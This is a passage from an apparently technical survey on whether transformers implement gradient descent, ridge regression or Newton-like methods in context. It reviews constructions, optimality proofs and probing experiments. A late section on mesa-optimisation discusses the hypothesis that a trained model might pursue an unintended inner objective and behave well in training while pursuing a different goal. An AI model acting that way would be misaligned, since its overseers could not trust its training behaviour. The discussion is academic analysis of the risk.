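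The program needs a width proportional to $d$ and a fixed number of layers per step, which Ding and colleagues put at eight layers with four heads. A pass through $n$ demonstrations takes $n$ times as many layers, so prompts with 40 pairs would need about 320. The main network that Akyürek and colleagues trained on such prompts had 16 layers, so it cannot have been running this program literally. They present the construction only as an upper limit on the resources needed.

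They also give a route to ridge regression. The closed formula requires the inverse of $X^\top X + \lambda I$, and inverting a matrix looks hard for a transformer. But each demonstration adds only the simple term $x_i x_i^\top$ to this matrix, and the Sherman–Morrison formula updates a known inverse after such an addition:

$$(A + x x^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}x\,x^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

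The update uses only multiplication, subtraction and division by a number, which the four operations can all perform. In the running example with $\lambda = 1$, the inverse starts as the identity. The input $(1,0)$ changes it to $\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, and $(1,1)$ changes it to $\begin{pmatrix}0.4&-0.2\\-0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}$. Multiplying by $X^\top y = (7,5)$ gives $w = (1.8, 1.6)$, the exact ridge solution. The network needs width proportional to $d^2$ because it has to store a $d \times d$ matrix.

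So the same architecture can run gradient descent or solve ridge regression exactly with no gradient steps. Proving that it can run gradient descent is no reason to prefer that over the exact solution as an account of what a trained network does.

### Which weights training favours in a single layer

The three optimality papers study one head of linear attention with joined tokens. Each training prompt has its own $w$, and both $w$ and the inputs are drawn from normal distributions. The training loss is the squared error on the query, averaged over all possible prompts rather than a finite sample.

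Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, ask which weights minimise this loss when the answers contain no noise. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix $A$ before taking the step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - A\,\nabla L(w_t).$$

With $A = \eta I$, this is ordinary gradient descent. Other choices of $A$ make the steps longer in some directions than in others, which helps when the inputs vary much more along some directions. They prove that one preconditioned step from zero achieves the lowest possible loss for a single layer, and they find the best $A$.

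A short calculation explains the formula. Let $S = \frac1N\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. Without noise, $\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i = S w$, so one step from zero gives the estimate $A S w$. This equals the true $w$ if $AS$ is the identity. A single fixed $A$ cannot achieve that for every prompt, because $S$ varies from prompt to prompt. The best compromise is $A = \mathbb{E}[S]\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]^{-1}$, where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts. For normal inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ this works out as

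$$A = \Big(\tfrac{N+1}{N}\,\Sigma + \tfrac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{N}\, I\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances. (The full proof also has to show that the layer gains nothing from the matrix entries that the construction sets to zero.) For long prompts, $A$ approaches $\Sigma^{-1}$ and undoes the uneven spread of the inputs. For short prompts, the second term makes the steps more cautious, much as a ridge penalty would. If the variances are 4 and 1, the ideal steps for long prompts are 0.25 and 1, but with ten demonstrations they shrink to about 0.20 and 0.63.

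When the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, $A$ is the learning rate $N/(N+d+1)$, which is 0.4 for two demonstrations in two dimensions. In the running example, a layer with these optimal weights would predict 1.4, where the layer with learning rate 1 predicted 3.5. The smaller step gives a lower average error over prompts.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, allow noise in the answers and prove a slightly stronger result for evenly spread inputs, namely that every set of weights that minimises the loss makes the layer compute one gradient step. They first rewrite the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weight vector and the ridge solution. Training therefore moves the layer towards ridge regression. But the layer cannot compute the ridge solution, because its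 output is a low-degree polynomial in the demonstrations and the ridge solution contains a matrix inverse.

The rest of the proof uses two symmetries to find the closest point to the ridge solution that the layer can reach. Flipping the sign of every answer gives an equally likely prompt, so all terms with an odd number of answers average to zero. Rotating all the inputs also gives an equally likely prompt, so the remaining averages are the same in every direction, which makes them multiples of the identity matrix. Replacing the ridge solution by $\eta X^\top y$, with a suitable $\eta$, therefore changes the loss only by a constant, and the minimum is exactly $\eta X^\top y$, a single gradient step from zero. For unevenly spread inputs, a change of variables turns this into a step preconditioned by $\Sigma^{-1}$. The proof assumes here that $w$ has covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, whereas Ahn and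 colleagues assume in their single-layer result that $w$ is spread evenly.

Mahankali and colleagues then drop the assumption that the answers follow a linear rule. The answers may come from a random neural network of any depth, provided that rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of the output leaves the family of rules unchanged. The best single layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss, perhaps with a different learning rate. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using any richer structure in the answers. The extension is good evidence that the result is robust, but it weakens the result as support for gradient descent. The layer has so few alternatives that it takes this step even on data for which a linear model is a poor choice.

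The loss is not convex, so gradient descent might in principle get stuck before reaching the minimum. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) prove that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to the same preconditioned step if the starting weights are small and have a particular form. The prediction multiplies two groups of trained weights, one from the values and one from the keys and queries, like a two-layer linear network. The proof relies on a starting point that keeps the two groups in balance throughout training. They leave convergence from other starting points open.

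They also show that on new prompts, the trained layer's error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by at most order $1/M + 1/N^2$, ignoring factors that depend on the dimension and spread of the inputs. Here $M$ is the number of demonstrations in the new prompt and $N$ the number in each training prompt. Longer test prompts don't reduce the second term. A layer trained on prompts with two demonstrations in two dimensions keeps the shrinkage factor of 0.4 it learned, so even with a million demonstrations in a new prompt, it would predict about 40% of the right value.

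The trained layer still predicts well with new values of $w$, noisy answers and unusual queries, but not when the spread of the inputs changes. Doubling all the inputs in a long prompt makes $S$ four times larger but leaves $A$ unchanged, so the prediction comes out about four times too large. Least squares would not have this error. Training on prompts with varied spreads does not fix the problem in a single linear layer, although Zhang and colleagues found larger, nonlinear transformers more robust. The layer has learned one fixed update tuned to its training data rather than a general method for linear regression.

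### Several layers

The results for deeper networks are weaker. Ahn and colleagues restrict the weights so that each layer changes only the answer entries, which forces an $L$-layer network to take $L$ preconditioned steps. Within this restricted family, they prove that the gradient of the training loss can be made arbitrarily small with weights for which every layer uses a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$. This is slightly weaker than proving that weights of this form include a critical point, where the gradient is zero and training can stop. The proof follows a path through weights of this form along which the loss falls at least as fast as it would under unrestricted training. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the gradient must become arbitrarily small along the path.

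This result doesn't establish that these critical points are the best ones, and the researchers show that the loss can have several. When they trained a three-layer linear network under the same restriction, with five-dimensional inputs and 20 demonstrations, its weights ended near the predicted ones and its loss was close to zero. When they also let the layers transform the inputs, they found critical points that correspond to GD++, the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues had fitted to their trained networks.

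For two layers with evenly spread inputs, they identify a global minimum, but only among symmetric matrices $A$. That restriction can matter. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis by Ott (2025), analyses a two-layer, two-dimensional network whose layers share the same weights. With 15 or more demonstrations, the best $A$ includes a rotation, so each step rotates the gradient as well as rescaling it. The broader term "gradient-based" describes such steps better than "gradient descent".

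### A non-zero start and a causal mask

In all the optimality results, the inner model starts at $w_0 = 0$, which is sensible when the training tasks average to zero. If the tasks cluster around some other $w_0$, it would be better to start there. The construction allows this if the value matrix contains $w_0$ and returns the error $w_0^\top x_i - y_i$ instead of $-y_i$, and the same matrices work in every layer. With $w_0 = (1,2)$ in the running example, the errors are −1 and −2, one step gives $w_1 = (2.5, 3)$, and the prediction for $(1,0)$ is 2.5.

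The query token's answer entry must now start at $-w_0^\top x_{\text{query}}$. If it starts at 0, as usual, the layer outputs only the change, 1.5, and another part of the network has to add the missing 1. The query's value is also no longer zero, so the query has to be excluded as a key from the first layer on. A transformer can do all of this, but the simple match between one layer and one gradient step depends on starting from $w_0 = 0$.

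Masking causes a more serious problem, because each position in a causal model such as GPT-3 attends only to itself and earlier positions, while gradient descent requires the errors on all the demonstrations at every step. This makes no difference with a single layer, since the query comes last and can attend to every demonstration. But from the second layer on, the model uses entries for the early demonstrations that previous layers updated without information from the later ones.

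Ding and colleagues compare this with a prefix mask, which lets the demonstrations attend to one another freely. With the prefix mask, and a small enough learning rate, the construction approaches the least-squares solution as layers are added. With the causal mask, each position in effect has its own inner model, and the stack converges to online gradient descent, in which every demonstration is used once, in order:

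$$w_{j+1} = w_j - \frac{1}{\|x_{j+1}\|^2}\,(w_j^\top x_{j+1} - y_{j+1})\,x_{j+1}.$$

Each update fits the newest demonstration exactly, even if this worsens the fit to earlier ones. In the running example, the first demonstration gives $w = (2,0)$ and the second moves it to $(3.5, 1.5)$. The prediction for $(1,0)$ is 3.5 after one layer and stays there with more layers, although the prompt contains $(1,0)$ with the answer 2. If the demonstrations are reversed, the prediction converges to 2. Because the step size never shrinks, the method may not converge to the least-squares solution even with unlimited demonstrations.

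Their experiments are consistent with this. With 16-dimensional inputs and 40 demonstrations, the causal version's squared error on the queries stayed above 0.1, while the prefix version's error kept falling. They also pretrained T5-family language models with each mask. With five demonstrations per question, the largest prefix model scored 39.5% on the exam benchmark MMLU and the causal one 30.5%. But this result is weak evidence about gradient descent in particular, since letting the demonstrations attend freely to one another should help under almost any account of in-context learning.

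The title of their paper also claims more than the theorem proves, because the theorem covers only one choice of weights. Akyürek and colleagues' ridge construction respects the causal mask and still reaches the exact solution by carrying results forward from one demonstration to the next. A causal transformer can therefore solve the problem optimally, though not with the weights that make gradient descent simple.

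### Putting the softmax back

Linear attention is the least realistic assumption in most of these proofs. Ahn and colleagues relax it slightly by replacing negative attention scores with zero. If the inputs are evenly spread and the weights are further restricted, the best single layer has the same structure as before but a different scale.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, treat the softmax itself, on classification problems. The inner model gives each class a score, and the loss is cross-entropy, the same kind of loss that language models use. They too start from zero, where all classes are equally likely. If $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, one gradient step gives the query the class scores

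$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}),$$

up to a constant that all classes share and that does not affect the probabilities. Linear attention can compute this.

They then take the gradient step in a richer space of features by replacing the dot product with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel is $\exp(-\|x_i - x_{\text{query}}\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. If all inputs have length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$, so the kernel is a constant times $\exp(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}/\sigma^2)$, which is the numerator of softmax attention. They interpret the denominator as a learning rate that adapts to the context and becomes smaller when many demonstrations lie close to the query.

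The algebra is correct, but the gradient descent interpretation is strained. Ordinary gradient descent fits a model before the query arrives, so its learning rate cannot depend on the query. A similarity-weighted average of the answers is also known as kernel smoothing, a statistical method that Nadaraya and Watson proposed in 1964 and that involves no gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues note the connection between their construction and kernel smoothing. The formula for a single softmax layer fits both the gradient descent and kernel smoothing descriptions.

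A different argument extends the linear theory to softmax attention on long prompts. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) considers tokens drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $\Gamma$. Softmax attention weights each token $z$ by $\exp(a^\top z)$, where $a$ depends on the query. Weighting a normal distribution this way only shifts its mean, from $m$ to $m + \Gamma a$. As the prompt grows, the output therefore approaches $W_V(m + \Gamma a)$, where $W_V$ is the value matrix. Since $a$ is a linear function of the query token, this limit is too, apart from the constant $W_V m$, which is zero when $m = 0$.

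They bound the remaining difference for finite prompts and show that it remains bounded throughout training. They can therefore extend results such as the convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues to a softmax layer, provided that the prompts are long enough. The required length depends on the dimension and the weights. The theorem does not cover a few dozen demonstrations in ordinary text, where the tokens are neither independent nor normally distributed.

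### What follows for models trained on text

The constructions answer one objection to the procedure claim, that a network with fixed weights could not run a learning algorithm or would need an impractical amount of computation to do so. Each step of gradient descent takes only one layer, and a network as deep as GPT-3 has many. The constructions don't show which of the possible programs, if any, a network learns from next-token training.

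The optimality theorems do concern training, but each identifies the best weights only for a specific kind of network and training problem, and language models match neither. Mahankali and colleagues argue that weak networks are still worth studying because a large language model has to handle many tasks at once, so it may have little capacity for each. Ahn and colleagues cite evidence that optimisers behave similarly on linear transformers and real language models. These are reasonable grounds for studying the simple case, but they don't identify the algorithm that a language model learns.

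Even for transformers trained on regression, the theorems support claims about what the model predicts better than claims about how it computes those predictions. Training a single linear attention layer favors a gradient step only because such a layer can do no better. Training would still reward a deeper network for ridge-like predictions, however the network computed them.

A single step from zero is also a limited example of gradient descent, because it uses only the original answers. Gradient descent begins correcting leftover errors, such as −1.5 and −1, at the second step. That requires at least two layers, and the proofs for that case mostly identify critical points and do not establish which of them training will reach.

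## Small transformers trained on regression: evidence for gradient steps

The theorems do not establish what deeper networks learn, but researchers can train such networks and compare them with known algorithms. Garg and colleagues did this in 2022 with a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer, using their random linear functions of 20 inputs. The model has softmax attention, MLPs and 9.5 million weights.

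### Predicting as well as least squares

The errors given here are squared errors divided by 20, so always predicting zero scores about 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares reaches exactly 0 at 20 demonstrations, because the answers contained no noise and 20 equations determine 20 weights. With fewer than 20 demonstrations, the transformer and least squares had about the same error.

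Memorisation does not explain this. Even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors seen in training would give an error of about 0.2. The network did about as well after training on only 10,000 different vectors, the best of which would give an error of 0.5.

The network also had much lower error than one gradient step. One comparison method estimated $w$ by averaging $y_i x_i$, which is equivalent to one step from zero with learning rate 1. A single step would not have matched the network even with the best learning rate, $N/(N+d+1)$, which leaves an average error of $(d+1)/(N+d+1)$, or 0.34 for 40 demonstrations in 20 dimensions.

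Garg and colleagues also measured how the model's prediction changes as the query changes. For a linear rule, this derivative is the weight vector. The model's derivative pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the least-squares solution, even with fewer than 20 demonstrations. The outcome claim is therefore well supported on prompts like those in training.

The transformer matches least squares less well when the inputs are rescaled. With 40 demonstrations, tripling all the inputs raised its error to 0.58, and shrinking them to a third raised it to 0.30, while least squares would still have made no error. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that prompts designed to mislead one-step gradient descent or least squares often fail to mislead GPT-2-type transformers, and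 vice versa.

Garg and colleagues compared only inputs and outputs, so none of this bears on the procedure claim. The same limit applies to a more suggestive result, with demonstrations from random two-layer neural networks. Given 100 demonstrations, the transformer had an error of 0.17, the same as a neural network trained on those demonstrations with Adam, a variant of gradient descent.

### One layer and one gradient step

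Von Oswald and colleagues designed their first experiments to test more directly whether a transformer carries out gradient descent. They trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with 10 demonstrations, joining each input and its answer into one token. Each input had 10 entries between −1 and 1, and every training step used fresh tasks. On 10,000 validation tasks, they compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent starting from zero weights. They tuned the step's learning rate, its only adjustable number, for the lowest average error.

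The layer and the gradient step gave almost identical predictions. Their sensitivities, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the entries of the query, were also almost identical. This is stronger evidence than a match on single queries. Both predictions are linear in the query, so if the sensitivities agree, the layer and the gradient step have in effect fitted the same inner model and will agree on every query that could follow those demonstrations.

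Inputs from outside the training range are a harder test, because learners that agree on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data. As the input range changed, the trained layer's error changed in the same way as the gradient step's. Least squares, which works for inputs of any size, would have behaved differently. Still, comparing predictions, sensitivities and results on unfamiliar inputs tests only the layer's output.

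Von Oswald and colleagues compared the weights of the trained layer with those of their construction by averaging the two sets, after correcting for differences of scale that do not affect the output. The layer with the averaged weights performed as well as either original. This suggests that training had found essentially the constructed solution, because averaging the weights of two networks with identical outputs can produce a network that behaves differently. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by $ab$ computes the same function with $a=b=1$ as with $a=b=-1$, but the average of the two, $a=b=0$, always outputs zero.

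Applying the trained layer repeatedly also tests whether it implements gradient descent. Training scored only the query's prediction after one pass, so the layer was not trained to leave the demonstrations in a useful state. If the layer follows the construction, though, the demonstrations' answer entries hold the remaining errors after one pass, and a second pass should take a second gradient step. When von Oswald and colleagues passed the output through the same layer repeatedly, scaling each update down a little, the loss kept falling much as it does in gradient descent.

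Together these results are strong evidence that the layer performs a gradient step using the weights that the theory describes. The later optimality theorems make this less surprising, but the convergence theorem requires starting weights of a special form, whereas the experiments reached the same solution from ordinary random weights.

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) prove in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that every layer of a linear transformer maintains a linear inner model, whatever its trained weights. The query's entry always has the form $-w^\top x_{\text{query}}$, where $w$ depends on the demonstrations. Because the architecture guarantees this part of the match, finding a linear inner model in such a network is not evidence for gradient descent. The evidence has to come from how $w$ changes between layers.

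### Deeper networks and GD++

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with shared weights across layers and five-layer networks with separate weights for each layer. Both generally beat plain gradient descent with the same number of steps, and their sensitivities no longer matched those of gradient descent. These results count against the procedure claim if it means plain gradient descent.

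Plain gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. The steep directions limit the learning rate, so progress along the shallow ones takes many steps. The variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++ reduces this problem by changing the inputs as well as the answers:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma\, X^\top X)\,x_j .$$

For a small positive $\gamma$, this shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. The curvature becomes more even, so the next step can be larger. A layer of linear attention can make this change while it takes its gradient step. A single-layer network gains nothing from the change because no later step uses the new inputs. This explains why the variant appears only in deeper networks.

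In the running example, where the answer is 2 for $(1,0)$ and 5 for $(1,1)$, the loss curves about 6.9 times as steeply in one direction as in the other. Transforming the inputs with $\gamma = 0.2$ gives $(0.6,-0.2)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$ and lowers the ratio to 1.8. Both methods leave errors of −1.5 and −1 after a first step with learning rate 1. A second plain step at the same rate changes them to −0.25 and 0.75. The transformed inputs allow a learning rate of 4, at which gradient descent would diverge on the original inputs, and a second step at that rate leaves errors of −0.06 and 0.40. The prediction for $(1,0)$ is then 2.06, compared with 2.25 for plain gradient descent and 2 for least squares.

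GD++ matched the trained networks closely in both loss and sensitivities. It has two fitted numbers, the learning rate and $\gamma$. Even with separate values of both for each of five layers, it would have only ten fitted numbers. A layer with one attention head and tokens of 11 entries has four 11-by-11 matrices, so five layers have 2,420 weights. GD++ is therefore a substantial compression of what the network does. However, von Oswald and colleagues introduced GD++ to account for networks that plain gradient descent did not fit, and an algorithm with extra adjustable parts is easier to match to data than one fixed in advance.

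The weights give less support for the five-layer model than for the one-layer model, because simply averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked. This doesn't refute the account, since different weights can carry out the same algorithm, as in the toy network above, but it means the case for five layers rests mainly on outputs. Ahn and colleagues' finding that GD++ corresponds to critical points of the training loss gives that case some independent theoretical support.

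"Gradient descent" is also a loose name for GD++, because Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that GD++ can converge as fast as second-order methods such as Newton's. Linear transformers don't learn GD++ on every regression problem, either. When the researchers varied the noise level from prompt to prompt, the trained networks outperformed GD++. The networks' layers rescaled the answers according to the noise and carried over part of earlier updates, as gradient descent with momentum does.

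The match weakens further as the network becomes more like a real transformer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match a gradient step. Two heads came much closer, though their sensitivities did not fully agree with those of gradient descent. The second head plausibly helps because $\exp(s)$ is roughly $1+s$ for small scores, so softmax attention behaves like linear attention plus a constant that the second head can subtract. Layer normalisation also weakened the match, because it removes magnitude information that a gradient step needs.

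### Training on sequences

All these networks trained on ready-made regression problems. The follow-up by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to language modelling by training transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. The items were vectors $s_1, s_2, \dots$, and in the simplest case each was a fixed linear function of the one before, plus noise:

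$$s_{t+1} = W s_t + \text{noise}.$$

Every sequence had a new random matrix $W$, which the network had to infer from the items so far. Each consecutive pair then acts as a demonstration, with $s_i$ as the input and $s_{i+1}$ as the answer. The inner model is a matrix $\Phi$, and its loss at time $t$ is

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \tfrac12\,\|s_{i+1} - \Phi s_i\|^2 .$$

When consecutive vectors were already joined in one token, a single layer of linear attention again learned one gradient step almost exactly, once the researchers tuned the learning rate and the starting value of $\Phi$. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that next-token training leads to such a step if the sequences meet a certain condition, and that otherwise a one-layer linear transformer generally does not learn plain gradient descent.

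Deeper networks face the problem of the causal mask, under which stacked gradient steps converge poorly. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore propose a different algorithm. Most layers leave $\Phi$ alone and gradually transform the current vector $s_t$ into an approximation of

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_i s_i^\top + \tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1} s_t .$$

After that, a single gradient step gives the ridge solution. Each earlier update can also be written as a gradient step, but that step changes one token's vector, not the weights of the inner model. This fits the broad description "gradient-based" but not the procedure claim.

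The evidence for this algorithm in trained networks comes from their weights and from linear probes. For a six-layer linear network, the researchers replaced the 3,200 weights of each head with a 16-parameter formula and lost almost no accuracy. But they found the formula hard to interpret as optimisation, so they turned to probes. Linear probes decoded both the next vector and the transformed version of $s_t$ more accurately from later layers and in longer sequences. The first result isn't specific to this algorithm, since any network that predicts well should make the next vector easier to decode with depth. Decoding the transformed $s_t$ is more specific evidence, but weaker than a causal intervention would provide.

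The researchers obtained similar results with complete transformers, including softmax, MLPs and layer normalisation. The first layer learned to join consecutive vectors, as the theory requires, by attending to the current and previous positions. The researchers also trained a linear attention layer to imitate one softmax layer, then replaced the softmax layer with it. From the second layer on, this barely affected the loss when the vectors had enough dimensions. This suggests that those softmax layers were working almost linearly in this setting, which addresses part of the objection to theories of linear attention.

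The error of a seven-layer transformer also fell with sequence length almost exactly as seven steps of the proposed algorithm predict. The researchers had tuned that algorithm for accuracy rather than to imitate the network, so fitting after the fact is a less likely explanation for this match than for the one with GD++. But the match is between error curves, and two good predictors could have similar curves for other reasons.

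They also designed a "mesa-layer", an attention layer that solves the ridge regression problem exactly. A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer outperformed standard transformers with seven layers. They take this as evidence for their account, but a layer built to compute the best solution should help on these tasks regardless of how ordinary layers work.

The most distinctive evidence is an early rise in loss on ordinary regression prompts, written as $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The researchers gave these prompts to their sequence-trained transformers without further training. As demonstrations were added, the loss rose and then fell. The eventual improvement shows that in-context learning of regression had emerged from next-item prediction. The proposed explanation for the early rise is that the network treats every neighbouring pair as a demonstration, including the meaningless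 pairs of $y_1$ with $x_2$ and $y_2$ with $x_3$. A least-squares learner given the same spurious pairs has the same early rise, and adding a trained separator token between demonstrations improved the network's predictions. These results support the proposed explanation of which data the network fits, but leave open whether it fits them by gradient steps.

An early workshop version of *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* hypothesised that transformers in general perform well because they have a built-in bias towards mesa-optimization. The later version limits its explanation to the settings studied and acknowledges that the sequences used there are far from language.

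### Mesa-optimisation

The title of the follow-up borrows a term from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser. Its objective, called the mesa-objective, can differ from the one used to train it.

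They worry that training might produce a powerful optimiser that nobody intended, and that this optimiser might pursue the wrong objective. Suppose a model learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors, a model that had learned to reach red things would competently head for the wrong object. In a more dangerous case, a model might behave well during training while pursuing a different objective.

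Researchers interested in this possibility saw the regression results as a first real example. The forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes the commenter davidad, who called the results "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that the networks contain no general method for taking gradients. Their weights fix the formula for one step on the squared loss, and nobody could redirect them to another loss by changing a stored objective. Nostalgebraist argued that if optimisers aren't required to have an objective that can be changed in this way, any program counts as optimising something.

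The objection is strong for a single layer, which computes one weighted sum without comparing alternatives. A deeper network that repeatedly corrects its errors is more like a search, though its objective is still implicit in the update rule. Hubinger and colleagues hold that being an optimiser depends on internal structure, not behaviour (a bottle cap keeps water in without optimising anything), so good predictions alone cannot show whether a network is an optimiser.

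Even if these networks are mesa-optimisers, we can learn very little from them about models with goals. The inner objective measures how well a matrix fits the numbers in the prompt. The network does not represent the consequences of its predictions or choose among actions, and it does not keep the fitted matrix after the prompt ends. Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about objectives and search procedures that extend to the real world. The spurious pairs are an example of an inner objective that suits the training data and fails on a new task, but the only result is a worse estimate of a matrix.

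*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the evidence for mesa-optimisation on simple supervised tasks as overwhelming. It states that a key unknown is which other objectives transformers can optimise in this way, and calls for more rigorous ways to distinguish mesa-optimisation from other forms of in-context learning.

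## Other algorithms that fit the same small transformers

The closest matches to gradient steps came from small networks with linear attention. When researchers trained ordinary softmax transformers on similar problems and compared them with more algorithms, they often found that an algorithm other than gradient descent fit better.

### The best match changes with depth and width

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on noise-free regression problems with eight-dimensional inputs. They compared the transformers' predictions with those of several simple learners: an average over the three nearest demonstrations, one gradient step on all the demonstrations, one pass of gradient descent over the demonstrations one at a time, ridge regression, and least squares. Least squares was clearly the closest to their best network, which had 16 layers. The squared difference between the two sets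 of predictions, divided by the number of dimensions, was below 0.01 for almost any number of demonstrations. With fewer than eight demonstrations, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the network's predictions matched those of the shortest one.

They then added noise to the answers and varied the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the variance $\tau^2$ of the true weights. Ridge regression now fitted best, and in every setting the best-fitting penalty was the optimal one, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$.

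Smaller networks behaved differently. On noise-free problems with fewer demonstrations than dimensions, one gradient step matched a one-layer network best, though still poorly. A single layer also has to pair each input with its answer here, which takes a separate layer in the constructions. Ridge regression best matched networks with two to four layers, and least squares best matched those with eight or more. A ridge penalty is not optimal without noise, so the shallow networks systematically fell short of the best answer.

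The three regimes might come from one procedure stopped at different points, rather than from networks switching algorithms as they get deeper. The candidate algorithms did not include gradient descent with several steps on the full set of demonstrations. Stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty, so a four-layer network that ran only a few steps of an iterative method could look like ridge regression.

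The width results are better evidence about which procedure the networks use. Networks needed vectors of only 16 entries to get close to ridge-like solutions in eight dimensions, and 32 entries in 16 dimensions. The construction for exact ridge regression stores a $d \times d$ matrix at one position, which takes 64 numbers in eight dimensions and 256 in 16. The trained networks must therefore have used a method that stores fewer numbers, or spread the matrix over several positions.

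The match with least squares is also imperfect. For a given set of demonstrations, a linear inner model always makes predictions that are linear in the query. Akyürek and colleagues found that the network's predictions were not fully linear when it had few demonstrations, and became so only as the number of demonstrations grew.

### What the probes recovered

Using problems with four-dimensional inputs, Akyürek and colleagues trained probes to decode $X^\top y$ (the sum of the inputs weighted by their answers) and the least-squares weight vector from the network's activations. Both became decodable deep in the network, $X^\top y$ at around layer 7 and the weight vector at around layer 12. A probe with a nonlinear layer did better than a linear one, so the network does not store these quantities in the direct form that the constructions use.

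A powerful probe can compute a quantity that the network never computed. As a control, the researchers trained a second transformer on problems in which every true weight was 1, so it had nothing to learn from the prompt. Probes recovered the same quantities much less accurately from that network, and they also did poorly on the first network's input layer. Both results suggest that the first network, rather than the probe, computed the quantities.

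The order of the two quantities, $X^\top y$ before the weight vector, is consistent with an algorithm that gathers statistics first and solves for the weights later. But gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares all use $X^\top y$, and every accurate method approaches the same weight vector. Probing for quantities that differ between algorithms, such as the partly fitted weights after a few gradient steps, would have been a sharper test. No one changed the decoded information to see whether the prediction changed accordingly.

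### A second-order method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deep transformers converge too fast to be running gradient descent. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which means that it uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use the curvature, which for linear regression is the matrix $S = X^\top X$. The example they use most is the iterative Newton's method, which improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $S$:

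$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y .$$

With a single input dimension, $S$ is a number $s$. Let $e_k = 1 - sM_k$ be the remaining relative error. Substituting the update gives $e_{k+1} = e_k^2$, so every iteration squares the error. With $s = 4$ and $M_0 = 0.1$, the error goes from 0.6 to 0.36, 0.13 and 0.017. Gradient descent instead multiplies the error by a constant. If that constant is 0.6, the error goes from 0.6 to 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13.

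The difference grows when the inputs are badly scaled. Suppose $S$ is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With the best fixed learning rate, each step of gradient descent removes only about 2% of the error. Newton's method can start from $M_0 = S/10{,}000$, which is exact in the first direction but has an error of 0.9999 in the second. Repeated squaring still reduces that error quickly.

| Method | Steps to 1% error | Steps to one-millionth |
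|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, best fixed rate | 231 | 691 |
| Iterative Newton | 16 | 18 |

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with the same setup as Garg and colleagues. To see what the network would predict at each depth, they froze it and trained a new linear readout for every layer. They also ran Newton's method and gradient descent on the same prompts. For each layer, they looked for the number of steps at which each algorithm's errors along the prompt were most similar to those of that layer's readout.

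From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some layers each made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The match in the last few layers is weak evidence, because by then the network and both algorithms are all close to the least-squares solution.

The researchers repeated the experiment with inputs whose variance was 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half. The network performed like 21 iterations of Newton's method, about as many as on evenly spread inputs, while gradient descent needed around 2,000 steps. They also chose the directions at random for every prompt, so no fixed matrix could correct the scaling of every prompt. This rules out the simple explanation that the network runs gradient descent with one fixed preconditioner learned during training, as in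 the single-layer theorems.

The fixed learning rate was not the only reason gradient descent did badly. Fu and colleagues also tried conjugate gradient, and it too was slower than the transformer. After $k$ steps, conjugate gradient reaches the lowest loss on the demonstrations that any $k$ gradient steps from zero could reach, whatever their sizes. The results are therefore strong evidence against the simplest form of the procedure claim, that each layer performs one ordinary gradient step.

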